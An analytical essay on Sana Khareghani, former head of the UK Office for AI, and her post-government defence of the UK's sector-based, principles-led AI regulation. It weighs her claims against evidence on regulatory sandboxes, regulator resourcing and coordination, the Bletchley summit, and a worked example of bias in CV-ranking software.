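# Sana Khareghani on UK AI regulation since leaving government

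## Who is Sana Khareghani, and what policy did she help to shape?

Sana Khareghani is a computer scientist and former civil servant who was the first head of the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, a unit set up in 2018 to run national AI policy. Under her, the office drew up the outline of what became "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", the white paper of March 2023. A white paper sets out government policy before the government acts on it, often before a law. This one proposed leaving AI to the UK's existing regulators. Khareghani left government before it was published, and has since spoken and written about AI policy from King's College London and Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme.

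She worked first in software engineering, at large companies and start-ups, and then as a management consultant. CogX's *Sana Khareghani*, a conference biography from her time in office, lists a computer science degree and an MBA from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and gives her civil service rank as deputy director. This is the most junior grade of the senior civil service, and its holders run teams and advise ministers, who make the decisions.

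### The Office for AI and the National AI Strategy

Her brief widened over time. Research Professional News' *Computer scientist to lead government's AI office* (2018) describes an office whose main job was to deliver the AI sector deal, an investment agreement between government and industry. Khareghani was to write an implementation plan for each part of the deal and decide how to measure progress. The office answered to the government's business and digital departments and supported the AI Council, a panel of outside advisers.

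Some biographies credit her with more than this. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Sana Khareghani* says she led the team to "invest £1billion in the UK AI ecosystem". The ministers' foreword to the Office for AI's *Algorithm*, a magazine promoting British AI, links "near £1 billion" to the sector deal. That deal already existed when she was appointed, and she oversaw the delivery of money that had already been committed.

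The same magazine lists the office's whole staff of 18, with her name first. It describes the office's mission as driving "responsible and innovative uptake of AI technologies" through work on data, skills and adoption. So the unit that drafted the UK's approach to regulating AI also had the job of getting more people to use AI. The office was not a regulator and had no powers over companies.

Its main product under Khareghani was the National AI Strategy of September 2021, a ten-year plan. The strategy assumed that progress in AI depends on access to people, data, computing power and finance, that AI would spread through most of the economy, and that governance would have to keep pace as it did. It had three aims:

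- to invest in the long-term needs of AI research and business
- to spread the benefits to all sectors and regions
- to get governance right, so as to encourage innovation and investment while protecting the public.

A timetable of actions for the next three, six and twelve months followed. Most were modest, such as a review of the country's computing needs, new visa routes, and a pilot of an AI Standards Hub to coordinate British work on technical standards. The six-month actions included a white paper on a "pro-innovation national position" on governing and regulating AI.

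### When she left

The best evidence suggests that Khareghani left government in 2022, after March. AIhub's *AI UK* (2022) reports her remarks on carrying out the strategy at a conference held on 22 and 23 March that year by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. She spoke in a session called "Breakfast with the Office for AI". In *How the UK set out to regulate AI*, Khareghani (2024) writes that she was no longer in government when the white paper appeared in March 2023.

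Two weaker sources help to date her departure from government. International Women's Day's *Book IWD Speaker*, a listing supplied by the speaker or her agency, says she founded a consultancy, SKB Advisory, in 2022, after leaving government. *The OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate*, a page from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes her as a former head of the office and a former co-chair of the group. It also lists a current co-chair from the UK's digital and culture department, which suggests the page was written before February 2023, when that department's digital brief moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Neither source gives the month she left, so it is uncertain whether she was still in post in July 2022, when the government published its first paper on AI regulation.

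The office continued for a while after she left. A successor, Sam Cannicott, ran it inside the new department, according to his OECD profile, *Sam Cannicott*. The department later absorbed it into an AI Policy Directorate, according to the government page *Office for Artificial Intelligence*.

By October 2023, Khareghani was Professor of Practice in AI at King's, according to a conference biography from CompTIA, an IT trade association. The King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) describes her as leading policy and public engagement for Responsible AI UK. The programme's website also lists her as deputy chair of its Ambassadors Council. Khareghani's 2024 article gives the programme's grant as £31 million, while the website gives it as £35 million. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research charity, made her a trustee in February 2024 (IFOW, 2024).

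### From strategy to white paper

The white paper took much longer than the six months the strategy had promised in September 2021, which would have meant publication by March 2022. At the Turing conference that March, it was expected later in the year. According to a British Academy roundtable summary, the Office for AI was working on the national position, with publication planned for 2022.

In July 2022, before the white paper, the government published a shorter policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee described it as the government's "emerging thinking", according to a note by the law firm Wiggin, *House of Commons Science and Technology Committee launches inquiry into the governance*. The paper set out six principles for existing regulators to apply and suggested a small layer of coordination between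 them. The committee opened an inquiry and took written evidence until 25 November, with the white paper still expected that year, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after that deadline. The government published the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023, a year behind the strategy's timetable.

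*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describes the 2022 approach as light-touch rules at the point of use, with no direct regulation of the technology. It says ChatGPT "galvanised" the worry that this might be insufficient. If Khareghani left in 2022, her office outlined this approach before most people had used a general-purpose chatbot, which matters when interpreting her views.

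The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) starts from industry's complaint that regulation was uncertain and inconsistent, because AI cuts across the remits of many regulators and is already covered by a patchwork of laws. It proposes context-specific regulation, in which each sector's regulator applies rules to the uses of AI in that sector and there are no rules for the technology itself. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State, uses the example of a chatbot. Using one to summarise a long article carries very different risks from using it to give medical advice, though the software may be the same.

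The regulators were to follow five shared principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles had no legal force of their own. The UK government expected to add a statutory duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have "due regard" to them, but said it would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked. The government would not create a new AI regulator. Its own staff would monitor the framework, assess risks across the economy, look ahead for gaps and support a regulatory sandbox, where firms try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

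The government responded to its consultation on 6 February 2024, according to APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024), the record of a meeting of the all-party parliamentary group on AI. By then ministers had hosted an international summit on AI safety and promised regulators some money. *Governance of AI*, a report by the Commons committee, notes that the government had confirmed its intention to pursue the principles-based approach. The committee was unhappy with the government's position on the statutory duty. In a UK Parliament transcript, its chair asks Donelan how a one-clause bill creating the duty could stifle innovation, and she begins her reply by pointing out that regulators have to adhere to legislation anyway.

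### A worked example: software that ranks job applicants

In *Reimagining AI Futures*, an essay for King's, Khareghani argues that a model for sifting job applications must actively correct for the scarcity of women in its historical data, or it will enforce the old inequality. For example, if most of the people a retailer hired over ten years were men, CV-ranking software trained on those records could continue to favour men.

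No single British regulator covered recruitment software in 2023. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforced the Equality Act 2010, under which a ranking method that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforced data protection law, which applies because a CV is personal data. If a recruitment agency ran the tool for the retailer, the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate also had an interest. These bodies would apply the principles roughly as follows.

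| Principle | What it would ask of the CV tool | Who could act in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | It works reliably and keeps applicants' data secure | ICO, on data security |
| Transparency and explainability | Applicants know that software ranks them, and broadly how | ICO |
| Fairness | It does not mark women down for being unlike past hires | EHRC on discrimination; ICO on fair use of data |
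| Accountability and governance | The retailer has assessed the risks and a named person answers for them | ICO |
| Contestability and redress | A rejected applicant can get a human review or compensation | ICO on review of fully automated decisions; an employment tribunal on compensation for discrimination |

Every legal power in the right-hand column predates the white paper. The white paper added a shared list of expectations, and people in central government to notice if, say, the EHRC and the ICO began to interpret "fairness" differently. In the hiring example, the duty not to discriminate lies mainly with the retailer, which may know very little about how the vendor built the model.

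### What she claims, and what kind of witness that makes her

Khareghani claims only limited authorship of the white paper. In the 2024 article she uses the plural, writing that while she headed the office "we came up with the outline framework" for it, and she also describes preparing its "bones". She says she left before it was published. The British Academy's summary supports her account of the office's role. There is no public record of how much of the framework was her own idea and how much came from her staff, ministers or the regulators they consulted.

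The outline she claims seems likely to be, in substance, the July 2022 framework, whether or not she was still in her post when it was published. She describes an approach that is context-specific, risk-based, coherent, and proportionate and adaptable, which matches the headings of the July 2022 paper almost word for word. Her principles also follow that paper's list, which separates the safe use of AI from its technical security, while the white paper combines them.

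Some of the white paper's additions are probably not her work. The 2022 paper had proposed only a small coordination layer. The white paper reports that feedback "often argued strongly for greater central coordination", and it lists more central functions in response. That feedback came in after July 2022, when she had left or was about to leave.

Khareghani ran the team that talked to the regulators, so she is about as well informed about the thinking behind the original design as a public witness can be. But she is not detached, because judging the white paper partly means judging her own work, and a former official has an obvious reason to present a design as the product of careful consultation. UK civil servants also keep a duty of confidentiality after they leave, so her silence about any quarrel inside government is poor evidence that there was none. She has other interests through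 her present work, since she leads policy for a programme that depends on public research funding, and a second Responsible AI UK profile describes her as a consultant and adviser in AI. None of this makes her account wrong, but it is a reason to check it against the documents wherever they overlap.

Khareghani appears from searches to have published only two signed pieces on AI policy since leaving government, neither much longer than a thousand words. The June 2024 article appeared in the journal of the Foundation for Science and Technology, a British charity that brings together scientists, officials and politicians. It is the only one of the two that discusses the white paper. The King's essay is undated, but it mentions ChatGPT, so it must have been written after November 2022. It is about responsible AI in general, covering bias, public trust, the global South and carbon emissions.

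There are also some reports of what she has said. Paul (2024), in *Need to understand tech and its impact on world*, interviewed her for a newspaper at a business conference in Calcutta in December 2024. The interview covered careers, women in technology and international standards, and mentioned British regulation only briefly. AIhub's account of the 2022 conference covers governance in more detail, but she was then a serving official presenting the government's position, and the reporter paraphrased her. The remaining sources are mostly conference and board biographies, which list her posts but not her opinions.

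## How does she defend the white paper's approach, and does the defence hold?

Khareghani's 2024 article began as a talk at the Royal Society in London on 28 February 2024, three weeks after ministers responded to the white paper consultation. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *Can Artificial Intelligence be regulated and if so how?* (2024) lists four other speakers: Stephen Almond of the ICO, Cosmina Dorobantu of the Alan Turing Institute, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, and John Gibson of the AI company Faculty. The foundation's journal prints summaries of talks from its meetings, which may explain why her text is short and loosely worded in places.

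Her main claim is that regulation makes innovation possible. Khareghani reasons roughly as follows:

1. Companies avoid changing how they work if they are unsure of their regulator, because "nobody wants to take the risk" of acting without its support.
2. They will therefore not adopt AI, or innovate with it, until they have clear guidelines.
3. The UK already has many regulators, and each is expert in its own field. She names the ICO for data and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) for its sector.
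4. Rules should therefore apply to particular uses of AI within a sector, and should be risk-based, coherent, proportionate and adaptable. By "coherent" she means simple, clear and predictable.
5. Regulators have to coordinate, so that everyone knows where one remit ends and the next begins, and so that they can help each other.

The point about cautious firms does not favour the white paper in particular. If firms need clear rules before they act, detailed legislation might serve them better than a list of principles. Her case for the British design rests on the expertise of existing regulators and on the unstated assumption that they can provide enough clarity without new law. She also wants rules to be both predictable and adaptable. These aims conflict, because a firm cannot plan around guidance that its regulator may soon rewrite, and she does not discuss this.

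### Do firms wait for clear rules?

Taken literally, the claim that there will be "no innovation" without clear guidelines is wrong. About 75% of UK financial services firms use AI, a higher rate than in other sectors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Treasury Committee published report on artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), a summary of the House of Commons committee's January 2026 report. They adopted it even as industry told the committee that a lack of clarity was having a "chilling effect on high-end AI adoption", according to The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services*.

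This evidence better fits a narrower version of her claim, that unclear rules do not stop firms using AI but may put them off the more ambitious uses. Even that version rests on testimony from an industry that wants written assurances from its regulator, and testimony cannot show how many projects firms dropped.

The 75% figure could also support her case. Finance is one of the most closely regulated sectors, so perhaps firms adopt more AI when they know their regulator well. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* (2026) reports that the industry has generally supported the sector-specific approach, and links that approach to rapid adoption. But banks also have large budgets, plenty of data and long experience with statistical models, and one sector's adoption rate is not enough to separate these causes.

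### The example of financial sandboxes

Khareghani supports her premise only by saying that the government "had to create financial sandboxes to encourage innovation". But a regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), created the sandbox, which it announced in 2015. A firm applies with a new product. If the FCA judges that the product is a genuine innovation, would benefit UK consumers and needs the regulator's help, it assigns the firm a case officer and grants a restricted authorisation. The firm tests the product on a limited set of customers and submits a final report after six months.

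*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied whether this helped financial technology firms to raise money. The FCA had accepted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. The paper used funding data from 2014 to mid-2019 to compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. This deals with part of the selection problem, since every firm in the comparison eventually passed the FCA's test. Firms raised about 15% more capital, or $700,000, over the two years after entry. A comparison with outsiders of similar age, industry and location, whose chief executives were of the same sex, gave almost the same figure, 15.1%. The peer-reviewed version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports better survival rates and more patenting.

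Some of the details fit Khareghani's explanation. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, as one would expect if the FCA's guidance produced the gain. But most of the gain came in the first two quarters after entry, and by the fourth it was no longer statistically significant. Cornelli and colleagues infer that investors treated acceptance as a certificate of quality. Such a certificate is valuable partly because few firms have one, so this benefit would shrink if every firm had one.

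A second team, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, was less sure that participants benefited at all. Their 2022 paper, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, paired each sandbox start-up with another founded in the same industry and year, giving 46 pairs for company accounts and 38 for fundraising. Sandbox firms did better than the firms they were paired with, but no better after the sandbox than before it. This suggests that the FCA was choosing stronger firms, although samples this small could easily miss an effect of 15%.

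Hellmann and colleagues did find a benefit for other firms. After one start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and existing ones raised more money. They suggest that competitors can copy a solution once the FCA has accepted it. For example, the FCA agreed that investors on a crowdfunding platform could certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same answer. This finding is the best support for Khareghani in either study, because it suggests that clarifying the rules for one firm also clarifies them for others. However, the FCA did not choose firms at random and may have drawn them from industries that were already growing quickly.

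The comparison with AI is weaker than she implies. A firm generally needs authorisation before it can sell regulated financial services, and the FCA said in a review quoted by Pinsent Masons that investors can be reluctant to work with firms that lack it. A sandbox lowers that barrier. A retailer that uses software to rank CVs needs no licence to do so, and its problem is working out how existing law applies. Sandboxes are also small. ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* reports just over 200 approved firms from more than 630 applications. The studies therefore measure the value of individual help from a regulator, which few firms that use AI will get.

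### Relying on existing regulators

Khareghani says little about what the regulators have done with their expertise. Almond, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk, says much more in his article in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *FST Journal* (2024). He argues that the white paper's principles are already core features of data protection law, and that the problems of governing generative AI are "largely not new".

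His evidence is the ICO's work over the previous year. It published guidance for developers in spring 2023 and launched an advice service for innovators that summer. In the autumn it issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over Snapchat's "My AI" chatbot, out of concern that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks to children. The ICO had not made a final decision when he spoke. Early in 2024 it began consulting on questions it could not yet answer, such as when it is lawful to scrape data from the web.

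Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, see strengths in using separate regulators. An AI system that informs medical decisions needs closer scrutiny than one that plans deliveries, and separate regulators can set different requirements for each. They can also act without waiting for a new statute, as the College of Policing did by issuing national guidance on live facial recognition. But Roberts and colleagues add that guidance can't protect people better than the law behind it does.

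The Snap case illustrates their point. The ICO could threaten Snap because data protection law gives it enforcement powers. So Almond makes a good case for principles backed by statute, which the white paper's principles were not. He was also defending his own institution's role.

### What regulators lack

Khareghani describes the regulators' difficulties as a lack of clarity on "remit, consistency and approach, to name a few". She says almost nothing about staff or money, except that the government's response included funding for regulators. The phrase "room for more expertise" appears only in the bullet-point summary above the article, next to a comment about the government needing help. It is unclear whether she or an editor wrote the summary, so the phrase is weak evidence that she thought regulators were short of specialists.

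The government had good reason to think regulators were unprepared. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2022 report it commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute, which found "significant readiness gaps". They add that public salaries compete poorly with industry salaries, which makes it hard for many separate regulators to recruit AI specialists.

In February 2024, ministers announced £10 million for regulators to spend on research and practical tools to monitor risks and opportunities in each sector, according to Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities* (2024). At the same time, they announced almost nine times as much for research hubs and a partnership with the US, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks*.

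That May, the Commons science committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient", as LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024) reported. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes the committee's calculation that, split equally among 14 regulators, the money would give each about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. Microsoft's turnover does not show how much a regulator needs, though. Each share would be about £714,000, enough to employ seven specialists for a year if each costs £100,000 including overheads. That would make a noticeable difference to a small inspectorate, but might not to the ICO or FCA.

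The shortage persisted in 2026. A witness told an inquiry by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights of "significant gaps in regulatory capability and resourcing", according to a UK Parliament transcript. In February 2026 the committee heard that regulators needed more funding and closer cooperation, as Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reported. Regulators benefit from more funding, so their own requests do not prove a shortage, but the Turing report and the science committee had reached similar conclusions.

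The example of finance suggests that money is only part of the problem. The FCA raises its budget from the firms it regulates, has binding rules and invented the sandbox. Yet in January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. The Bank rejected the "wait-and-see" description in its reply, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). But nearly three years after the white paper, firms in the sector Khareghani uses as her example were still asking how the existing rules applied to AI.

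### Who coordinates the regulators?

Khareghani gets some of the history of coordination wrong. She describes the "Digital Regulation Coordination Forum" and the principles as if both grew out of the white paper work. The forum, whose correct name is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), predates that work. According to Roberts and colleagues, the Competition and Markets Authority, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom set it up in 2020, and the FCA joined in April 2021. The government did not promise a white paper until that September. The error may have been introduced when someone condensed the talk, and her argument for coordination does not depend on it, but it makes the white paper's arrangements sound more developed than they were.

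The forum does some of what she wants. In his article, Almond describes its planned AI and Digital Hub, which would answer innovators' questions about how the law applies when a product falls under more than one of the four regulators. But membership of the forum is voluntary, as Lewis Silkin (2026) notes, and most of the 14 regulators that the government asked for AI plans are not members. These include the MHRA, one of Khareghani's own examples, and the EHRC, which would handle discrimination by the CV-ranking tool.

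The white paper proposed that central government staff clarify who was responsible for what. Roberts and colleagues thought its central functions "sound promising on paper", but found little detail on their staff or budget. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI" and called the law "patchy and confused". The framework had been in place for over three years by then, so this counts seriously against the part of her argument that depends on coordination.

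### Can voluntary principles give firms certainty?

Critics of the white paper often share Khareghani's premise that firms will not act without their regulator's support. If that is true, firms need to know how the regulator will behave, and a principle without legal force does not commit the regulator to anything.

Roberts and colleagues make this case most fully. The white paper gave regulators no new powers or funding, and two regulators could interpret the same principle differently, which might confuse firms or lead them to look for the most lenient route. They also reject the idea that weaker rules encourage innovation, because scandals and legal challenges would make organisations hesitate. They wanted the government to put the principles into law immediately and to fund the central functions properly.

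Politicians have made the same argument more bluntly. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told PoliticsHome in February 2024 that regulators had "no teeth" and that people adopting AI "still want certainty". In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026), another member of the House of Lords, argues that the voluntary approach fails to "enable, empower, and optimise the UK AI opportunity". His reasoning is close to Khareghani's, but he uses it to call for a new law.

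One reasonable reply comes from Greg Clark, who then chaired the Commons science committee. He told PoliticsHome that the EU was legislating before it knew what legislation it needed, but that he would want faster action if companies ignored their regulators or if a gap in powers emerged. A statute can be unclear too. Roberts and colleagues point out that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, forced the EU to revise its draft AI Act, and that the draft left doubt about which systems would need an outside audit.

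Both sides use "certainty" to mean both knowing that someone will enforce a rule and knowing what the rule requires in a particular case. The critics are right about enforcement, because voluntary principles add nothing to the powers regulators already had. A statutory duty would help less with knowing what a rule requires. The proposed "due regard" duty, for example, would not have told a retailer how to test its CV software for bias. Only detailed guidance from the EHRC or the ICO could do that.

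In finance, David Geale of the FCA told MPs that existing rules already put individuals "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI, according to The Stack, yet firms still said the position was unclear. Regulators warned at the February 2026 hearing that statutory powers alone would not be enough, Computer Weekly reported. Khareghani's argument therefore holds only if regulators have enough specialists to write good guidance and some reason to write it promptly. A legal duty could have given them that reason, but the white paper relied on goodwill.

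Guidance cannot solve every problem, though, because developers sell general-purpose models to firms in many sectors and no sector regulator oversees how they build them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) says that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. That looks like the gap in powers that Clark said would justify faster legislation. Khareghani's article does not mention general-purpose models, although she spoke more than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

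The UK could fill the gap and still keep her framework. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, says the country could keep its existing arrangements and add new powers, resources and a statutory basis for regulators.

### "Somewhere in the middle"

Khareghani ends by comparing the UK with the EU and the US. She writes that the UK started with applications, the EU took a different approach, and the US "is looking at the whole thing". She thinks it does not matter where a country starts, and suspects that "the answer will be somewhere in the middle".

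Dorobantu gave a more detailed comparison at the same event, and the Foundation for Science and Technology printed it straight after Khareghani's article. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk. Spam filters face no new duties, chatbots must be identified as AI, high-risk systems face many obligations, and social scoring is banned. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover. Dorobantu nevertheless saw the EU and British approaches "slowly converging towards a healthy middle". Khareghani also sees common ground, describing the British approach as risk-based like the EU's.

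Her prediction is too vague to test, because she does not say whether she expects countries to adopt the EU's risk categories as guidance or as law. Where a country starts may also matter. Roberts and colleagues expect many international companies to follow EU rules everywhere, because running two sets of procedures is costly. For some kinds of AI, Britain's lighter rules would then have little effect, and British ministers would have less influence over the rules companies follow.

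Her description of the US is also out of date. She was probably thinking of President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes as covering discrimination, privacy, workers and safety reports from developers of the most advanced models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. By July 2025, the same paper described the UK as less cautious than the EU but more willing than the US to address risks, which would put the UK itself in the middle.

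## What has she said about AI risks, the Bletchley summit and later governments?

Khareghani's fullest statement on the risks of AI is her King's essay, "AI for Everybody". It is undated but probably from late 2023 or soon after. The King's page for the series pairs it with the last of four videos. Michael Cook, a computer scientist at King's, mentions "this year's AI Safety Summit", held in November 2023, in the essay paired with the first video.

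Khareghani begins with *Jurassic Park*, the 1993 film in which scientists recreate dinosaurs and lose control of them. One character complains that the scientists asked whether they could do it and never whether they should. Khareghani concludes that anyone about to design an AI model should ask, "Does the world need this?" Her examples are about harm from ordinary use, and none involves AI escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon.

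### The risks she names

To reduce bias, she wants developers to build in fairness, accountability and transparency from the start, including in how they collect data. In the hiring example, this would make the vendor that builds the CV-ranking software responsible, whereas British equality law mainly holds the retailer that uses it responsible. The retailer would need to find out what the vendor had done about bias, and she does not say how it could do this.

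Her account of the Global South is mainly about data. She says many poorer countries have more urgent concerns than AI, such as security, poverty and health. Funding for AI and access to the digital platforms that generate training data are also uneven. As a result, she argues, a minority of the world's population designs the models and supplies most of the data, and AI ends up solving "the problems of the few rather than the many". She also fears "solutions that are looking for problems".

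She asks for inclusive international collaborations in which countries like the UK play an active role, but she names no measures. *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a report from the AI Fringe, a week of public events held alongside the Bletchley summit, proposes some. Responsible AI UK helped prepare the report's academic section, which calls for AI systems that work in languages other than English and for research networks that gather data from the Global South. The section also mentions Responsible AI UK's scientific meetings with India, Ireland and Singapore. All three already have substantial AI research, so such meetings may do little for the countries Khareghani is most worried about.

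A simpler obstacle to taking part is getting a visa. *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023) describes a Fringe session where Linda Bonyo, founder of the Lawyers Hub, spoke about her own journey to get into the UK for these discussions and asked about the 10,000 other African lawyers who could not get visas.

The last risk Khareghani raises is environmental. Large models and the data they need add to carbon emissions, and she wants the scale of each solution to match the problem. For example, a retailer that only needs to know whether applicants can drive could put a tick box on its form instead of using a language model. She gives no figures for emissions and does not say who should measure them. The academic section of the AI Fringe report goes further and suggests standards that would require long-term impact assessments for AI projects. But its editors say it does not represent any individual's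 views, so it is not evidence of what Khareghani would support.

### Who decides what the world needs?

Her test works best for a product with a single purpose. A vendor can sensibly ask whether retailers need software to rank CVs. The question is much harder to ask about a general-purpose model, because the same model might summarise articles, screen applicants or give medical advice, and the developer does not control which. The answer also depends on who gives it, because a company will usually conclude that the world needs its product.

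Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology at University College London, proposed a more demanding version in August 2023. The AI Fringe report describes his "Weizenbaum test", which he named after the early chatbot developer Joseph Weizenbaum. Its questions are who will benefit from a technology, who will bear the costs and whether the technology is reversible. Outsiders can check a company's answers, and Stilgoe wants the public's view of the effects to count. Khareghani addresses her question to developers, though she also wants civil society to play a larger part in creating solutions.

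She names three bodies that work to make AI responsible:

- Universities, she says, have always had responsible AI "at the heart of their work". This is generous to her own profession, and she offers no evidence for it.
- Government pays for research and sets the rules.
- Industry shares data and computing power, and has to keep its "ethical and responsibility hats on".

Civil society is not on this list. It first appears in the essay as a group that the others should include more, and appears as their partner only at the end.

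She asks industry to restrain itself because "technologists are making progress faster than regulators". This is hard to reconcile with her later claim, in the June 2024 article, that companies will not innovate until they have clear guidelines, because companies that are waiting for regulators cannot also be ahead of them.

She may have had different companies in mind. OpenAI released ChatGPT without waiting for a British regulator, but a hospital or a bank might well wait before using it. Context-specific regulation mainly affects users like these and does much less to constrain the developers, who are moving quickly. For the developers, she relies largely on conscience.

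### Public trust and adoption

Khareghani links AI safety to adoption through public trust. She argues that AI could make people much more productive, but that the gain depends on how many use it. In her view, people need to feel that they understand AI, that it is safe and responsible, and that it helps with problems they actually have before they will use it. She thinks "we're not doing a good job" of explaining the technology or including civil society, and she holds government, industry and AI experts responsible for fixing this.

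She made a similar argument when she defended the white paper, but it was about companies needing confidence in their regulator rather than the public needing confidence in the technology. In both cases, she treats safety as a condition for getting the benefits of AI.

Cook's essay in the same series is a problem for this argument. He describes an "uncritical adoption" of AI, in which people increasingly rely on it in the legal and health systems without knowing whether it is safe. If he is right, people can adopt AI well before they have good reason to trust it. Many people also have no choice. A job applicant cannot opt out of a retailer's CV software and may not even know it exists. Their distrust is more likely to lead to complaints or legal claims than to lower use.

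A little evidence supports her view. During the Fringe, the People's Panel on AI, made up of 11 members of the public, spent four days attending sessions, questioning experts and trying out generative AI tools. One facilitator reported that several left with fewer fears and a more positive attitude. However, the group was small, the report comes from someone who helped run it, and few people will ever spend four days learning about AI.

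The panel's experience also suggests that involving people matters more than explaining AI to them. According to the AI Fringe report, communication campaigns alone cannot create trust, and people need chances to discuss AI and explore its limits. Panel members also wanted binding rules with consequences for companies that broke them. Khareghani asks for better communication and more inclusion, but she does not say in her essay what power the people consulted should have.

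### The Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

The summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, brought together governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers. King's College London's *AI Fringe hosts King's artificial intelligence experts* (2023) says the aim was to consider the risks of AI, especially frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and how internationally coordinated action could reduce them. The AI Security Institute's *First AI Safety Summit* reports that those present agreed that the risks from advanced AI are significant and that testing is important.

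The government set up the AI Safety Institute that same month. In the foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". According to the website of the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, its work includes testing leading AI systems before their public release and informing policymakers in the UK and allied governments. It therefore examines the models themselves, which the white paper's framework largely did not cover, but it is a research organisation and not a regulator.

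Khareghani's signed work contains one sentence about the summit, in the June 2024 article. She writes that the government hosted it just before responding to the white paper consultation, and that it focused on the "safety and security of AI systems". She does not say whether the summit succeeded or had the right focus. She also does not mention the institute, which was almost four months old when she gave the talk the article is based on.

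Her public remarks from the week of the summit were about the Fringe. In a statement that King's published on 30 October, she said Responsible AI UK wanted the Fringe to show British research to the world, and saw a chance to work with organisations abroad "to make AI technologies work for all of us". She was promoting her programme and did not discuss the government's agenda.

She also spoke on a Fringe panel that day. In *Responsible AI Research* (2023), Responsible AI UK advertised the panel as contrasting the programme's consultations around the UK with "the AI summit outputs", although the summit did not open for another two days. Neff, who led the programme's strategy group, says the panel's theme was the risk that discussions of responsible AI ignore regional economies. That theme fits the concern with inclusion in Khareghani's essay, but Neff does not record what each speaker said.

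Khareghani was not among the five academics who assessed the summit three weeks afterwards in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023).

Her essay is a short piece in a series about making AI work for everyone, a theme that would favour everyday harms over frontier AI whatever her own priorities were. She may have cared more about everyday harms, or she may have thought frontier risks important and left them to others.

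### Two records that do not give her view

Khareghani attended a private discussion of AI governance on 16 January 2024, during a visit to London by Ulrik Knudsen, the OECD's deputy secretary-general. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *Global AI Governance and Generative AI Round table* (2024) lists the attendees and the points discussed, but does not attribute the points to individuals. Participants discussing the Bletchley summit praised the UK for engaging China and for bringing together people from different professions, but some felt there had been too much self-promotion and "not enough decision making".

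Other points resemble those in her essay. Someone asked whether AI's value justified its energy use, and someone asked how to include countries that were still left out. But any of the other attendees could have raised these points, including Gopal Ramchurn, her colleague at Responsible AI UK, other academics and several politicians.

The second record is a summary of the February 2024 Royal Society event where she gave her talk on the white paper. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *The debate* opens with a speaker's complaint that the UK's AI safety agenda "has gone down a rabbit hole". The speaker felt that the government had concentrated on research and neglected other ways to manage risk. The summary does not name the speaker, so this is not evidence of what Khareghani thought.

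### UK policy since July 2024

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie quotes the pledge in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and urges a Labour government under Andy Burnham to keep it.

In January 2025, the government responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals for expanding the country's computing power and use of AI. The prime minister called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" in his foreword to the response (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response*, 2025).

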